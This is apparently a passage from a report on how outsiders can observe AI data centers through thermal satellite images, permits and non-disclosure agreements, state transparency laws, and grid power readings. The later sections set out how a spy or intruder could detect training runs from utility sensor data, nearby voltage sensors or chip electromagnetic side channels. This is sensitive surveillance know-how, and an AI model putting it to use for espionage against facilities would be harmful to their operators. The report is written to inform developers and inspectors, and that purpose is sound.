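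The British company SatVu sells thermal images in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters. One of the large fans in Omaha would span less than two pixels, so an analyst could tell a warm row of towers from a cold one but would need an ordinary photograph to count the fans. Public satellites such as NASA's Landsat are much coarser. "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building," SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, says in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026).

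SatVu markets its thermal satellite images to investors who want to know when a data center starts up. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the change in heat is often visible days or weeks before the operator announces the start-up. In Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, a SatVu vice president lists the signs: air conditioning switches on, substations begin to give off heat, and water cooling starts.

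The company has published little evidence for this. Its main example is a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) described as showing "near-real-time activity". The image came from HotSat-1, a satellite that worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so it was about two years old when SatVu released it. The image suggests that the camera can distinguish active from idle equipment, but a single image can't show a site starting up. The site is a bitcoin mine, and an analyst can't tell from heat alone whether chips are mining bitcoin or running AI.

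SatVu's next satellite, HotSat-2, reached orbit on March 30, 2026. Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show three energy sites and no data center. One is a Cuban refinery, which the satellite photographed two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. This is the best public sign that thermal images can show activity before it is announced, though SatVu chose the example itself.

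SatVu also promises continuous monitoring regardless of the weather, which is hard to believe because its satellite passes over any one place only briefly and its infrared camera can't see through thick cloud. The company wants a constellation that can photograph a site 20 times a day, which would make the promise more realistic. For now, a developer should expect outsiders to see occasionally which halls are warm. It also can't count on SatVu to keep the pictures from its adversaries. The National reports that the company intends to sell to everyone except customers in countries under British trade embargoes, such as Russia, and even those customers could try to buy through somebody else.

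### How visibility falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten studied whether inspectors could find undeclared computing under an international treaty. They compared the cooling equipment at facilities of three sizes with that on ordinary American buildings. A developer can also use their analysis to work out which of its sites will be identifiable in overhead images.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
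|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units | 43% of commercial buildings have similar air conditioning |

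The largest of these facilities needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it stands out because a building that small seldom has an array of cooling towers next to it. The smallest fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and may fail below that. They base this threshold on a small test, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller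 sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. A program that never misses a large data center may still mistake many warehouses for data centers, and someone then has to check them. This may explain why Koopmanschap and Barten sound more confident than the Federation of American Scientists. An adversary that already has a place name faces the easier task of recognizing the data center in a picture.

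A leading developer's main training sites are far above any of these thresholds. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has about 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A developer can't expect to hide such a site and gains more by protecting what happens inside. A small site used to answer customers' requests may go unnoticed from above even though it holds a full copy of the model weights.

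All of this assumes that nobody has deliberately hidden the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the top of that range difficult to conceal, but stress that the uncertainty is large.

### What images cannot show

An image doesn't show who is using the computers. AI developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, often under secret agreements, and Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify the tenant. It marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative, although Google owns the chips there. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI names three users: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips. The power and cooling estimates can't show how the three divide the capacity.

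Overhead images don't show what a data center is computing, because its halls give off heat whatever the chips are doing. Cooling equipment indicates a site's peak capacity, but the sites in Epoch AI's database typically average only 60% to 80% of that. Images also don't show which buildings are working together. Epoch generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, but a developer might use half a campus for a training run or combine several campuses.

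The hypothetical developer from the previous section wanted to keep the building and start date of its March run secret. An analyst with good images could find all four of its data centers and see which had opened a new hall. She would then think the run was more likely to be in that building, but she would need other evidence to tell a training run from a busy month of customer requests.

Nothing in an image reveals how capable a model is or where copies of its weights are.

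### What a developer can do at the site

A developer has several lawful ways to make images less useful to an adversary without withholding anything from regulators and inspectors.

A developer has the most influence over what can be seen from above before it buys the land. A site that clears a large stretch of countryside stands out on free images, as Amazon's did in Mississippi. In an area that already has many data centers, new cooling towers stand out less, and analysts have more trouble telling which building matters. But analysts also visit such areas more often, as the discoveries in New Albany show. The main drawback of being selective is delay, because a developer that turns down a site with available power may wait years for another. Wherever it builds, the size of the halls and their cooling equipment will usually remain visible.

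*Enclosing the cooling equipment* makes capacity harder to estimate. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. The enclosure takes up space and must still let heat out, which gets harder as chips use more power per square meter, so Epoch expects the design to become less practical.

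Floor area still gives an analyst a rough estimate of power capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which studied 403 sites, found that the two correlate strongly and used this to fill gaps in its data. Images taken before the roof goes on may also help, because the foundations can show how many rows of computers the operator has planned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Amazon's design makes its capacity harder to judge but its ownership easier to identify. Epoch recognized the Mississippi site by its resemblance to the one in Indiana. Amazon could vary its buildings, but it would then lose the savings from repeating one design.

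On a *shared campus*, where several companies use the same site, an analyst can estimate the total capacity but not one tenant's share. But the developer has less control over who comes near its machines, because its neighbors have their own staff and contractors. A neighbor can also make the site a target, as military customers did in Bahrain if Iran's explanation is true. Sharing a site hides a tenant's identity only until one of the companies announces it.

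Large campuses commonly open in stages. Epoch AI notes that companies don't always explain this in their announcements, which confuses outsiders about a site's capacity. With a *phased start-up*, a developer can run research or customer requests in each hall as soon as it is ready, so that observers can tell from the heat when the hall opened but not when a training run began.

Keeping finished halls in use costs little if the developer has useful work for the chips, but leaving them idle to confuse observers would be expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and network equipment at about $26 billion per gigawatt, or $2.6 billion for a 100 MW site. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, the site wastes about $43 million for each month it sits idle. Observers could still see the construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI could tell that OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico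 wasn't running yet, because no building had a finished roof or any sign of active cooling.

A vague announcement also works better than a false one, which images can contradict. In April 2025, Khazna, which was building a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone who compared the images with the press release had a reason to distrust the company's next announcement.

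### Overflight and photography

A developer can forbid photography on its own land and put a clause about it in contractors' agreements. It has much less power over people who photograph the site from a public road or the air. Drones matter because they fly low and can photograph a building from the side. Epoch used drone images for its estimate of Colossus 2.

The Federal Aviation Administration (2026) proposed a rule in May that would let operators of certain fixed sites in the United States request restrictions on drone flights. Applicants would have to justify the restriction on grounds such as safety or national security. The eligible sectors include information technology, according to DroneLife (2026), and the rule would create two levels of restriction. Operators who saw an unauthorized drone could call the police, but the rule would not physically stop the drone. It would therefore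 deter hobbyists and curious competitors more than a foreign intelligence service. Drone pilots would also have to know where the restricted airspace was, so the restriction would mark the site as important.

Banning all flights over data centers would also hurt the public, who would lose a way to check what developers build. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation, and the company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. A developer that restricts flights for security reasons should ensure that authorities can still inspect everything the photographs would have shown.

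Drone rules don't affect satellites, but governments have some influence over the companies that sell satellite images, at least in wartime. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that in April 2026 the American firm Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. The US government had asked all imagery providers to do so. The request was voluntary, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and was meant to keep adversaries from using the pictures to target American and allied personnel. An AI developer can't order such a blackout, and an American request doesn't bind a country with its own satellites. The blackout also couldn't protect anything an adversary had already photographed.

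Iran's video of the Stargate campus, for example, appeared the day before Planet's announcement. The Next Web (2026) reports that the video showed a blurred satellite view, then switched to sharp night-vision footage of the site. The video contained no proof that Google had blurred the view, though its caption implied that it had.

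## Permits, purchases and non-disclosure agreements

Public records about a data center project often exist before anyone clears the land, when satellite images can't yet show it. The records may also give an analyst the place name she needs to search the images. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* advises residents to look for new projects in planning agendas, land sales, tax agreements, utility filings and permit applications. A foreign intelligence service can read many of the same documents without sending anyone to the town.

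### The records a project creates

The order varies, but a large American site usually leaves records in roughly this sequence.

| Record | When it appears | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Land sale | Before construction, sometimes before any announcement | Location, area and the buyer's name, which may be that of an unfamiliar subsidiary |
| Zoning application | Before construction | Number, size and position of the buildings |
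| Air and water permits | Before the equipment may run, often before construction | Number and size of turbines or backup generators, expected water use |
| Grid connection | Often years before the site reaches full power | Power in megawatts, and when the utility expects to supply it |
| Tax incentives | When officials approve the deal | Planned investment and jobs, often the company's name |
| Equipment orders | A year or more before opening | Type and quantity of equipment, if the supplier or buyer talks about it |
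| Financing and securities filings | From the signing of major contracts onward | Cost, lenders, opening dates and sometimes the main customer |

The power figure is especially useful because an analyst can use it to estimate computing capacity before there is any cooling equipment to count. She can also work out from the grid connection date roughly when the first hall could open, though not when a training run will start in it.

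Equipment orders are private contracts, so outsiders learn of them only if someone mentions them. An order can still help to date a project. A fuel supplier quoted in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) says the wait for large generators is a year or more. If a developer orders generators for a new site in January, it probably doesn't plan to open the site before the following January. Companies have the least freedom to withhold financial records, because publicly traded companies generally have to tell investors about contracts large enough to matter to their finances.

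All these records describe what a company plans or has permission to do, which may differ from what it builds, as the extra turbines at xAI's first Colossus site showed.

### Colossus 2 and Delta Forge 1

xAI's Colossus 2 servers are near Memphis, Tennessee, but the company installed gas turbines for them across the state line in Mississippi. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* reports that Epoch AI thought xAI might have done this to get regulatory approval faster. An analyst who searched only Tennessee's records could have found the building and missed part of its power supply. But the arrangement didn't hide the turbines, because it gave Mississippi's authorities a reason to keep records on the project too.

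Epoch AI's sources include turbine permits, land-use maps and images. Satellite images of xAI's Colossus 2 showed that the turbines were connected and the battery facilities complete. Epoch took the chip count from a public statement by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operational, a more exact number than any permit or photograph would have given.

The start of a smaller project, Delta Forge 1 in Boyce, Louisiana, is better documented. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* traces it to December 2024, when the developer, Applied Digital, signed its first secrecy agreements with members of the state's economic development agency. Residents heard rumors toward the end of 2025 but couldn't find any information. Members of the local development board signed agreements in January 2026 and approved the deal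 at a public meeting on April 23, with little discussion. The state announced it in May.

The announcement gave a cost of $3.6 billion and a first phase of 300 megawatts, enough for very roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. By late summer, fences were up and machines were clearing the 300-acre site, which could begin operating in mid-2027. The secrecy lasted about 16 months and ended more than a year before the first chips were due to run. Michigan Public names the developer but no tenant, though the tenant would matter more to an adversary interested in AI models.

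### Secrecy agreements, code names and subsidiaries

A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract whose signers promise not to reveal certain information. Public officials often sign NDAs for data center projects. At least five state senators, the local tax assessor and every member of the development board signed one for Delta Forge 1. The agreements used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", which let officials discuss the project without naming the company. A developer can also buy land or apply for permits through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

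These methods keep a developer's name out of documents that anyone can search. Tom's Guide reports that they have sometimes also confused state officials in Texas, which is a separate problem. A developer that uses a subsidiary to hide its name from thieves can still tell the permitting authority who owns the subsidiary.

The most cited figure on how common NDAs are comes from Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, who studied Virginia in 2025. They found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities that had an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to AI Now Institute's *NDAs*. Michigan Public describes the 31 as projects, which would make the finding stronger. A locality counts if it has signed an agreement, even if it handled other data centers openly, so the study doesn't show that 80% of projects were secret. The researchers warned that the true number of localities with NDAs could be higher.

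These secrets tend to come out. Stacie McDonald, a consultant who helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena, "It's the worst kept secret ever." She said the workers at the site tell the whole town. In Louisiana, reporters used public records requests to obtain at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, including those for Delta Forge 1. Anyone who reads one of these agreements learns the project's code name, which they can search for, and the name of a person who knows about the project.

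NDAs alone are weak evidence of a data center, because economic development agencies have long used them for many types of projects, including those covered by the 54 in Louisiana. But if an analyst also knows that an unfamiliar company has bought 300 acres and asked the utility for 300 megawatts, few other explanations remain.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Chip purchases might be easier to hide than land purchases because they don't require public hearings. Even so, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming a company, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

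A large buyer should therefore assume that outsiders know roughly how many chips it has. A single order is harder to see. A purchase of 100,000 chips is only 0.5% of the world's stock, and an analyst working with yearly totals might not be able to tell whether it arrived in March or June.

Knowing who owns a chip also reveals little about where it is or how it is used. Koopmanschap and Barten note that tracing a chip to its owner may not reveal the building where it runs. Capacity that an AI developer rents appears under the landlord's name. Smaller sites are harder to trace because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

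The hypothetical developer with four rented sites therefore gains more from hiding when and where its chips will be delivered than from hiding their total number. It could ask suppliers not to announce its orders, and it could buy equipment for all four sites under one contract and assign it to buildings later. A supplier's employee who saw the contract would learn the quantity but not which site would get the new cluster. However, suppliers like to advertise large customers and may ask for a higher price to keep quiet. Late assignment also works only if the four buildings can take the same equipment.

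### What residents say, and how the industry answers

This secrecy most affects a project's neighbors, who have to live with its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. "The information should have been available before decisions were made, not after," said Shannon McManus, a resident of Boyce and former sheriff's deputy. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives told residents that an environmental study had found the impact negligible, then said they wouldn't release the study.

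In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Noël makes the broader case that people often learn of a project too late to influence it. In the desert city of Tucson, Arizona, Amazon Web Services and the developer Beale Infrastructure negotiated behind NDAs for nearly two years while residents knew nothing about the projected water use. In Shreveport, Louisiana, people learned of a $12 billion Amazon investment, and of a proposal to sell the company up to five million gallons of water a day, only when the governor announced the deal. According to Noël, xAI also used NDAs and shell companies for its Memphis data centers, and residents heard about the project only weeks before it started operating. Noël is a campaigner and chooses the worst cases, but they support her main point.

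Secrecy can also affect the price the public pays. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, says developers who control information have an advantage in negotiations. A developer comparing several counties knows what each has offered, while each county may know only its own offer.

Developers and development agencies say that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with officials keep competitors and rival towns from learning which sites a company is considering, and protect any trade secrets in its engineering plans. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, says that without the agreements "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." She argues that companies share more information, and with more officials, when those officials have signed NDAs.

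Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, admits that NDAs feel "sneaky" to people and says he would like to do without them. He uses them mainly because of securities law. The company is publicly traded, so plans for an unannounced campus may count as inside information, and an official who bought shares after hearing about them could break the law without realizing it.

Bourgeois's claim is too strong. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data center without NDAs. Its officials posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the complete contract online. Residents still worry about the project, but they know what the parish has promised the company. This case shows that a very large project can go ahead with such openness, though not that every developer would accept it.

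Cummins has a better argument, but it applies only before the public announcement, so it can't justify withholding the environmental study in June, a month after the state announced the deal. The trade secret argument still applies after the announcement, but it covers less information. Kenny Havard, the president of West Feliciana Parish, accepts it for proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives.

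None of the developers and officials who defended NDAs to Michigan Public and Saxena mentioned foreign spies. A developer with a security reason for an NDA can separate what residents need to know from what would help a thief or saboteur. Noël wants companies to publish at least the identities of the developer and operator, the number and size of the buildings, their energy and water use, the power source, the tax incentives, and the expected noise and light. She doesn't ask for floor plans, network layouts or the dates of training runs.

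Power is the one serious overlap, since residents need the number of megawatts to judge the effect on their grid and an analyst can use it to estimate computing capacity. But the analyst could make a fair estimate from images once the cooling equipment is in place, so the developer loses perhaps a year or two of secrecy by publishing the figure early.

### State laws against secrecy agreements

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order on August 18, 2026, that bars state agencies under his authority from entering NDAs with data center developers and removes AI data centers from the state's fast-track permit program. The order doesn't cover agreements signed by counties and towns. A state senate committee has since approved a bill that would cover local governments too, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (October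 1).

Delaware has gone further with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), which prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that deny the public information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more. The local broadcaster WBOC reported that the bill, as introduced, would make such agreements "void and unenforceable". The Senate passed it 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3, both in June, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The governor has signed it, according to *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a list of Delaware bills updated on September 16.

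Most other attempts have stalled. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced similar bills by late August, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature. Miller attributes the difficulty partly to opposition from business groups. The last step listed for Maryland's bill in the Maryland General Assembly's *Economic Development Activity*, for example, is a Senate hearing on March 5. New Jersey's Senate passed a ban in the fall, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (October 29, 2026). Some local governments have acted on their own. Pima County, Arizona, now requires NDAs to expire and the details to become public 90 days before a county body votes.

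California requires disclosure instead. From January 1, 2027, anyone seeking a discretionary permit for a data center of 10 megawatts or more must give the local authority information about its energy use and noise, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills Addressing Energy And Noise Reporting* (2026). The operator must also report to the California Energy Commission once the site has power. National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) lists electrical capacity, water consumption and on-site generation among the subjects of these reports. Whoever runs the whole facility must file the report, even if others rent space there. An AI developer that rents one hall therefore doesn't have to file, and the reported capacity is for the whole site, not the developer's share.

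Some companies have also said they will stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft announced this in March 2026, Amazon in October, and OpenAI in the week of the November elections, though OpenAI made an exception for some confidential business information. Saxena points out that these promises don't always cover partners and contractors. One of OpenAI's projects in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

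### Whether an NDA stops a spy

Secrecy can only delay the discovery of a large site's location, size and power supply. Officials have to approve the project, the utility has to connect it, and neighbors will see the building. The owner's name usually comes out too, often because the owner announces it. A developer has a better chance of keeping a tenant's identity secret, though a developer that needs to impress investors may want to reveal it. Floor plans, supplier contracts and the use of each hall can stay private for years because the public seldom has a reason to see them.

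An NDA with a local government probably does little to protect against a foreign intelligence service. It gives the developer a legal claim against an official who talks, but it doesn't stop a spy from reading that official's email. An NDA can also increase the number of targets if, as Bourgeois argues, it encourages companies to bring more officials into the discussions. Many of these officials will be part-time board members or small-town staff who lack the means to resist a capable attacker.

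An NDA makes an adversary's search harder. An adversary can automatically scan public filings from a thousand counties, but if the records aren't public, it has to suspect a particular county and find a source there. The extra work may deter a criminal group, but not a state that has made the developer a priority.

The timing further reduces the benefit of secrecy, because there was no model to steal or training run to interrupt during the 16 months of secrecy in Boyce. Learning of the project early would have helped a government forecasting American computing capacity, and perhaps a saboteur who wanted to tamper with equipment before delivery. A developer worried about tampering should focus on confidentiality with its suppliers, since a county official is unlikely to know which factory is building the transformers or when they will ship.

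Keeping a project secret from residents can also make the site easier for adversaries to study. The town hall meeting in Boyce was livestreamed on Facebook, and reporters obtained NDAs that name people who knew about the project early. In West Feliciana, a spy can download the contract, but it was written for publication, so the parties could decide in advance what to leave out.

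## Electricity use and electromagnetic emissions

A utility's records show how much power a data center is allowed to draw. Once the site is running, measurements of its actual power draw can also show what kind of work its chips are doing, because training a large model makes the load rise and fall in a regular rhythm. A satellite can show that a hall is warm, but the hall's heat changes far too slowly to reveal this rhythm.

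### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same step, called an *iteration*, a very large number of times. In each iteration, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results so that they all start the next iteration with the same parameters, which means none can continue until the slowest has finished.

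*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, uses recordings from a real training job to explain how training affects the electricity supply. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute, but may drop close to idle power while they exchange results. Tens of thousands of chips do this together, so the load of the whole site rises and falls. Most of the fluctuation in the recordings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles a second.

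Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this load to study its effects on the grid. They use a cycle frequency of about 1 Hz because reports of grid disturbances had linked AI data centers to oscillations near that frequency. In the model, the computing phase takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results.

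A training run that draws 100 megawatts (MW) at its peak can power about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If its power use drops by 30% about once a second, the site's load swings between 100 MW and 70 MW. If the chips compute at full power for 0.7 seconds of each cycle and exchange results for 0.3 seconds, the average load is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MW.

The drop varies by job. For part of *fine-tuning*, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, Ko and Zhu use 80% instead of 30%. The drop is smaller if the chips can keep computing while some of their results are still in transit. Owners of the newest data centers haven't published measurements, so Ko and Zhu took their figures from smaller systems and earlier studies.

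Inference servers aren't synchronized. Requests arrive at different times, and each server continually adds new ones to its queue and drops finished ones, so one server's peak tends to coincide with another's dip. Suppose the 100 MW site has 10,000 servers, each of which varies in power by 3 kW. If they all vary together, the total varies by 30 MW. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the total typically varies by 3 kW × √10,000, or 0.3 MW. Real servers aren't completely independent, since a busy afternoon raises the load on all of them, but that happens over hours rather than seconds.

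### A data center in Virginia

In July 2025, after a transmission line went out of service, engineers at the Virginia utility Dominion Energy noticed that the power on a neighboring line was swinging by 10 to 15 MW. They suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100 MW data center whose load rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. The load had been swinging this way before the outage, which only redirected the data center's power onto the line the engineers were watching.

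The team then reviewed about a year of stored readings, starting with the month the data center first drew power. The load oscillated at 0.7 Hz during the first summer, but that frequency did not recur. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz oscillation appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

An adversary with this archive could have listed the dates when the data center's work changed, but would have had more trouble explaining the changes. Even the engineers couldn't say what caused each pattern, and their paper doesn't establish that the data center was training AI. Even if it was, the rhythm of a training run depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each iteration, the network and the chips, so an outsider can't tell from a new rhythm which of them has changed.

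The swing also faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation it divided among several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no significant effect. Much larger oscillations can travel further. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that in 2019 a turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation that was still 50 MW when it reached New England. A spy there could have recorded it, but would have needed readings from many other places to find its source.

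### Detecting a run with a power meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests how reliably a meter on a site's power supply can reveal a training run. The method is meant for inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement, but a spy with the same readings could use it too.

The simulations of a data center's power draw used Ko and Zhu's model. In some, one large training run took 90% of the AI load, and in the others inference replaced that run. Both kinds also included several small training and fine-tuning jobs, which gave the background power draw its own weak periodic swings.

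The rhythm of a real training run drifts because chips overheat, network links become congested, and each iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. A program that looks for a fixed frequency therefore loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only a little from one piece to the next.

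Kimpson and colleagues set the detection program's threshold so that it gave a false alarm in 1% of the recordings without a large run. It then detected at least 96% of the runs that nobody had tried to hide. The better of two simpler tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. Hiding a run from the meter was costly and usually failed over a day of observation.

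The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the program found only a third of the runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

A detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give a likelihood ratio of 96. An analyst who thought there was a 10% chance of a run in a particular building would raise her estimate to 91% after a positive result from a single five-minute recording. In the earlier example, she needed job advertisements, a supplier's announcement and full hotels to reach an estimate almost as high.

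A recording deserves less trust than these results suggest, because all the data were synthetic. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference part from what is known about serving software, and they haven't compared it with recordings from a real site. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the program will give more false alarms.

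The program also responds to any load with a suitable rhythm. Scientific calculations that repeat the same loop can have such a rhythm, as can inference on large batches of stored requests. A chip's own power controller can also produce one, and the researchers measured a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single Nvidia A100. If one in ten sites without a large run had such a load (an invented figure), the program would give a false alarm at about 11% of them. The likelihood ratio would then fall to about 9, and the analyst's estimate would fall from 91% to 49%.

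Longer observation removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a batch job that runs every day. An inspector can ask the operator what else is running and record the site when it is known to be doing no training, but a spy usually can't do either.

### What slower and faster readings show

Most readings of a site's power cover intervals too long to show the run's rhythm. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. In 15 minutes, the 100 MW run goes through about 900 cycles, and a billing meter records only their total energy, 91 MW × 0.25 hours = 22.75 megawatt-hours. A steady load of 91 MW would give the same figure, so nobody can recover the rhythm from it.

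The billing data still show the size of the load and when it changed. If a hall's load jumps from 10 to 91 MW one night in March and stays there day and night for two months, anyone with the data can time the jump to the nearest quarter of an hour. Like a warm hall in a thermal image, the jump doesn't prove that a training run began. But the billing data would come close to revealing the building and the start date, which the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections wanted to protect.

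| Reading | Typical rate | What it shows about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes | Average load, and when it changes |
| Grid control system | About one a second | Load changes over several seconds, the rhythm only unreliably |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 a second | The rhythm and how it drifts |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | The rhythm, and faster effects of the site's power equipment |
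| Probe on one chip's power cable | Millions a second | The kind of work that chip is doing |

### Who could get the readings

A utility employee is in the best position to observe the rhythm of a data center's power use. Utilities monitor the grid's voltage and current many times a second with sensors called *phasor measurement units*. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) write in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that these sensors are already widespread and work well between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, a range that includes the usual rhythm of training. A grid engineer, or a contractor who maintains the database of sensor readings, could observe this rhythm from an office in another city.

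Utilities will probably collect more of these readings, because they need them to keep the grid safe. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto it, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that the American utility Southern Company limits a site's oscillations to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 30 MW swing would probably break that limit, which the utility can enforce only if it measures the load quickly enough. Grid operators also require large data centers to submit computer models of their load. Even before a site draws any power, a spy could learn from such a model what swings the developer expects.

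An intruder in the utility's computers could copy years of readings at once. The billing system holds only the slow figures, but the system that operators use to control the grid receives about one reading a second from each substation. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) simulated three data centers and showed that such readings can be used to detect when several sites' loads move together and which substations take part. This would help a spy learn whether a developer had combined several campuses for one training run, which satellite images can't show. But the simulated episodes lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so the result doesn't show that one reading a second is enough to follow a one-second rhythm.

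A third possibility is a sensor near the site, which requires no access to the utility. When a large load rises suddenly, the voltage on nearby lines dips slightly, and Nvidia warns that other customers can notice these changes. A spy in a building on the same local lines might be able to record the rhythm from an ordinary socket, although other customers' equipment also disturbs the voltage. The current in a power line also produces a magnetic field that rises and falls with the load, but the field weakens quickly with distance because the currents in the line's three conductors largely cancel. None of these studies tested a hidden sensor outside a data center's fence. The fading of the swing in Virginia suggests that a sensor would have to be close, probably on the near side of the next large substation.

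### Emissions from the chips

Every wire that carries a changing current, including those inside a server, gives off an electromagnetic field. This field is a side channel, and a sensor next to a chip can pick up far more from it than a meter at the edge of the site. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the field with a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip, without cutting into the cable. The experiment produced 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these, a program could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't encountered before.

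Power readings can reveal even more about inference. *Energon* (2025) found that different language models produce different patterns of power use on data center chips, which can help an observer identify the model.

A spy would have trouble repeating either experiment from outside. The coil took ten million readings a second on a cable inside a server, so an intruder would need to open the server or tamper with it before delivery. Little of this detail leaves the building through the power lines. A chip can change its power use within microseconds, but Cheerla reports that the electronics in its power supply keep the whole site's power draw from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds. The one-second rhythm is slow enough to pass through, but these electronics smooth out signals thousands of times faster.

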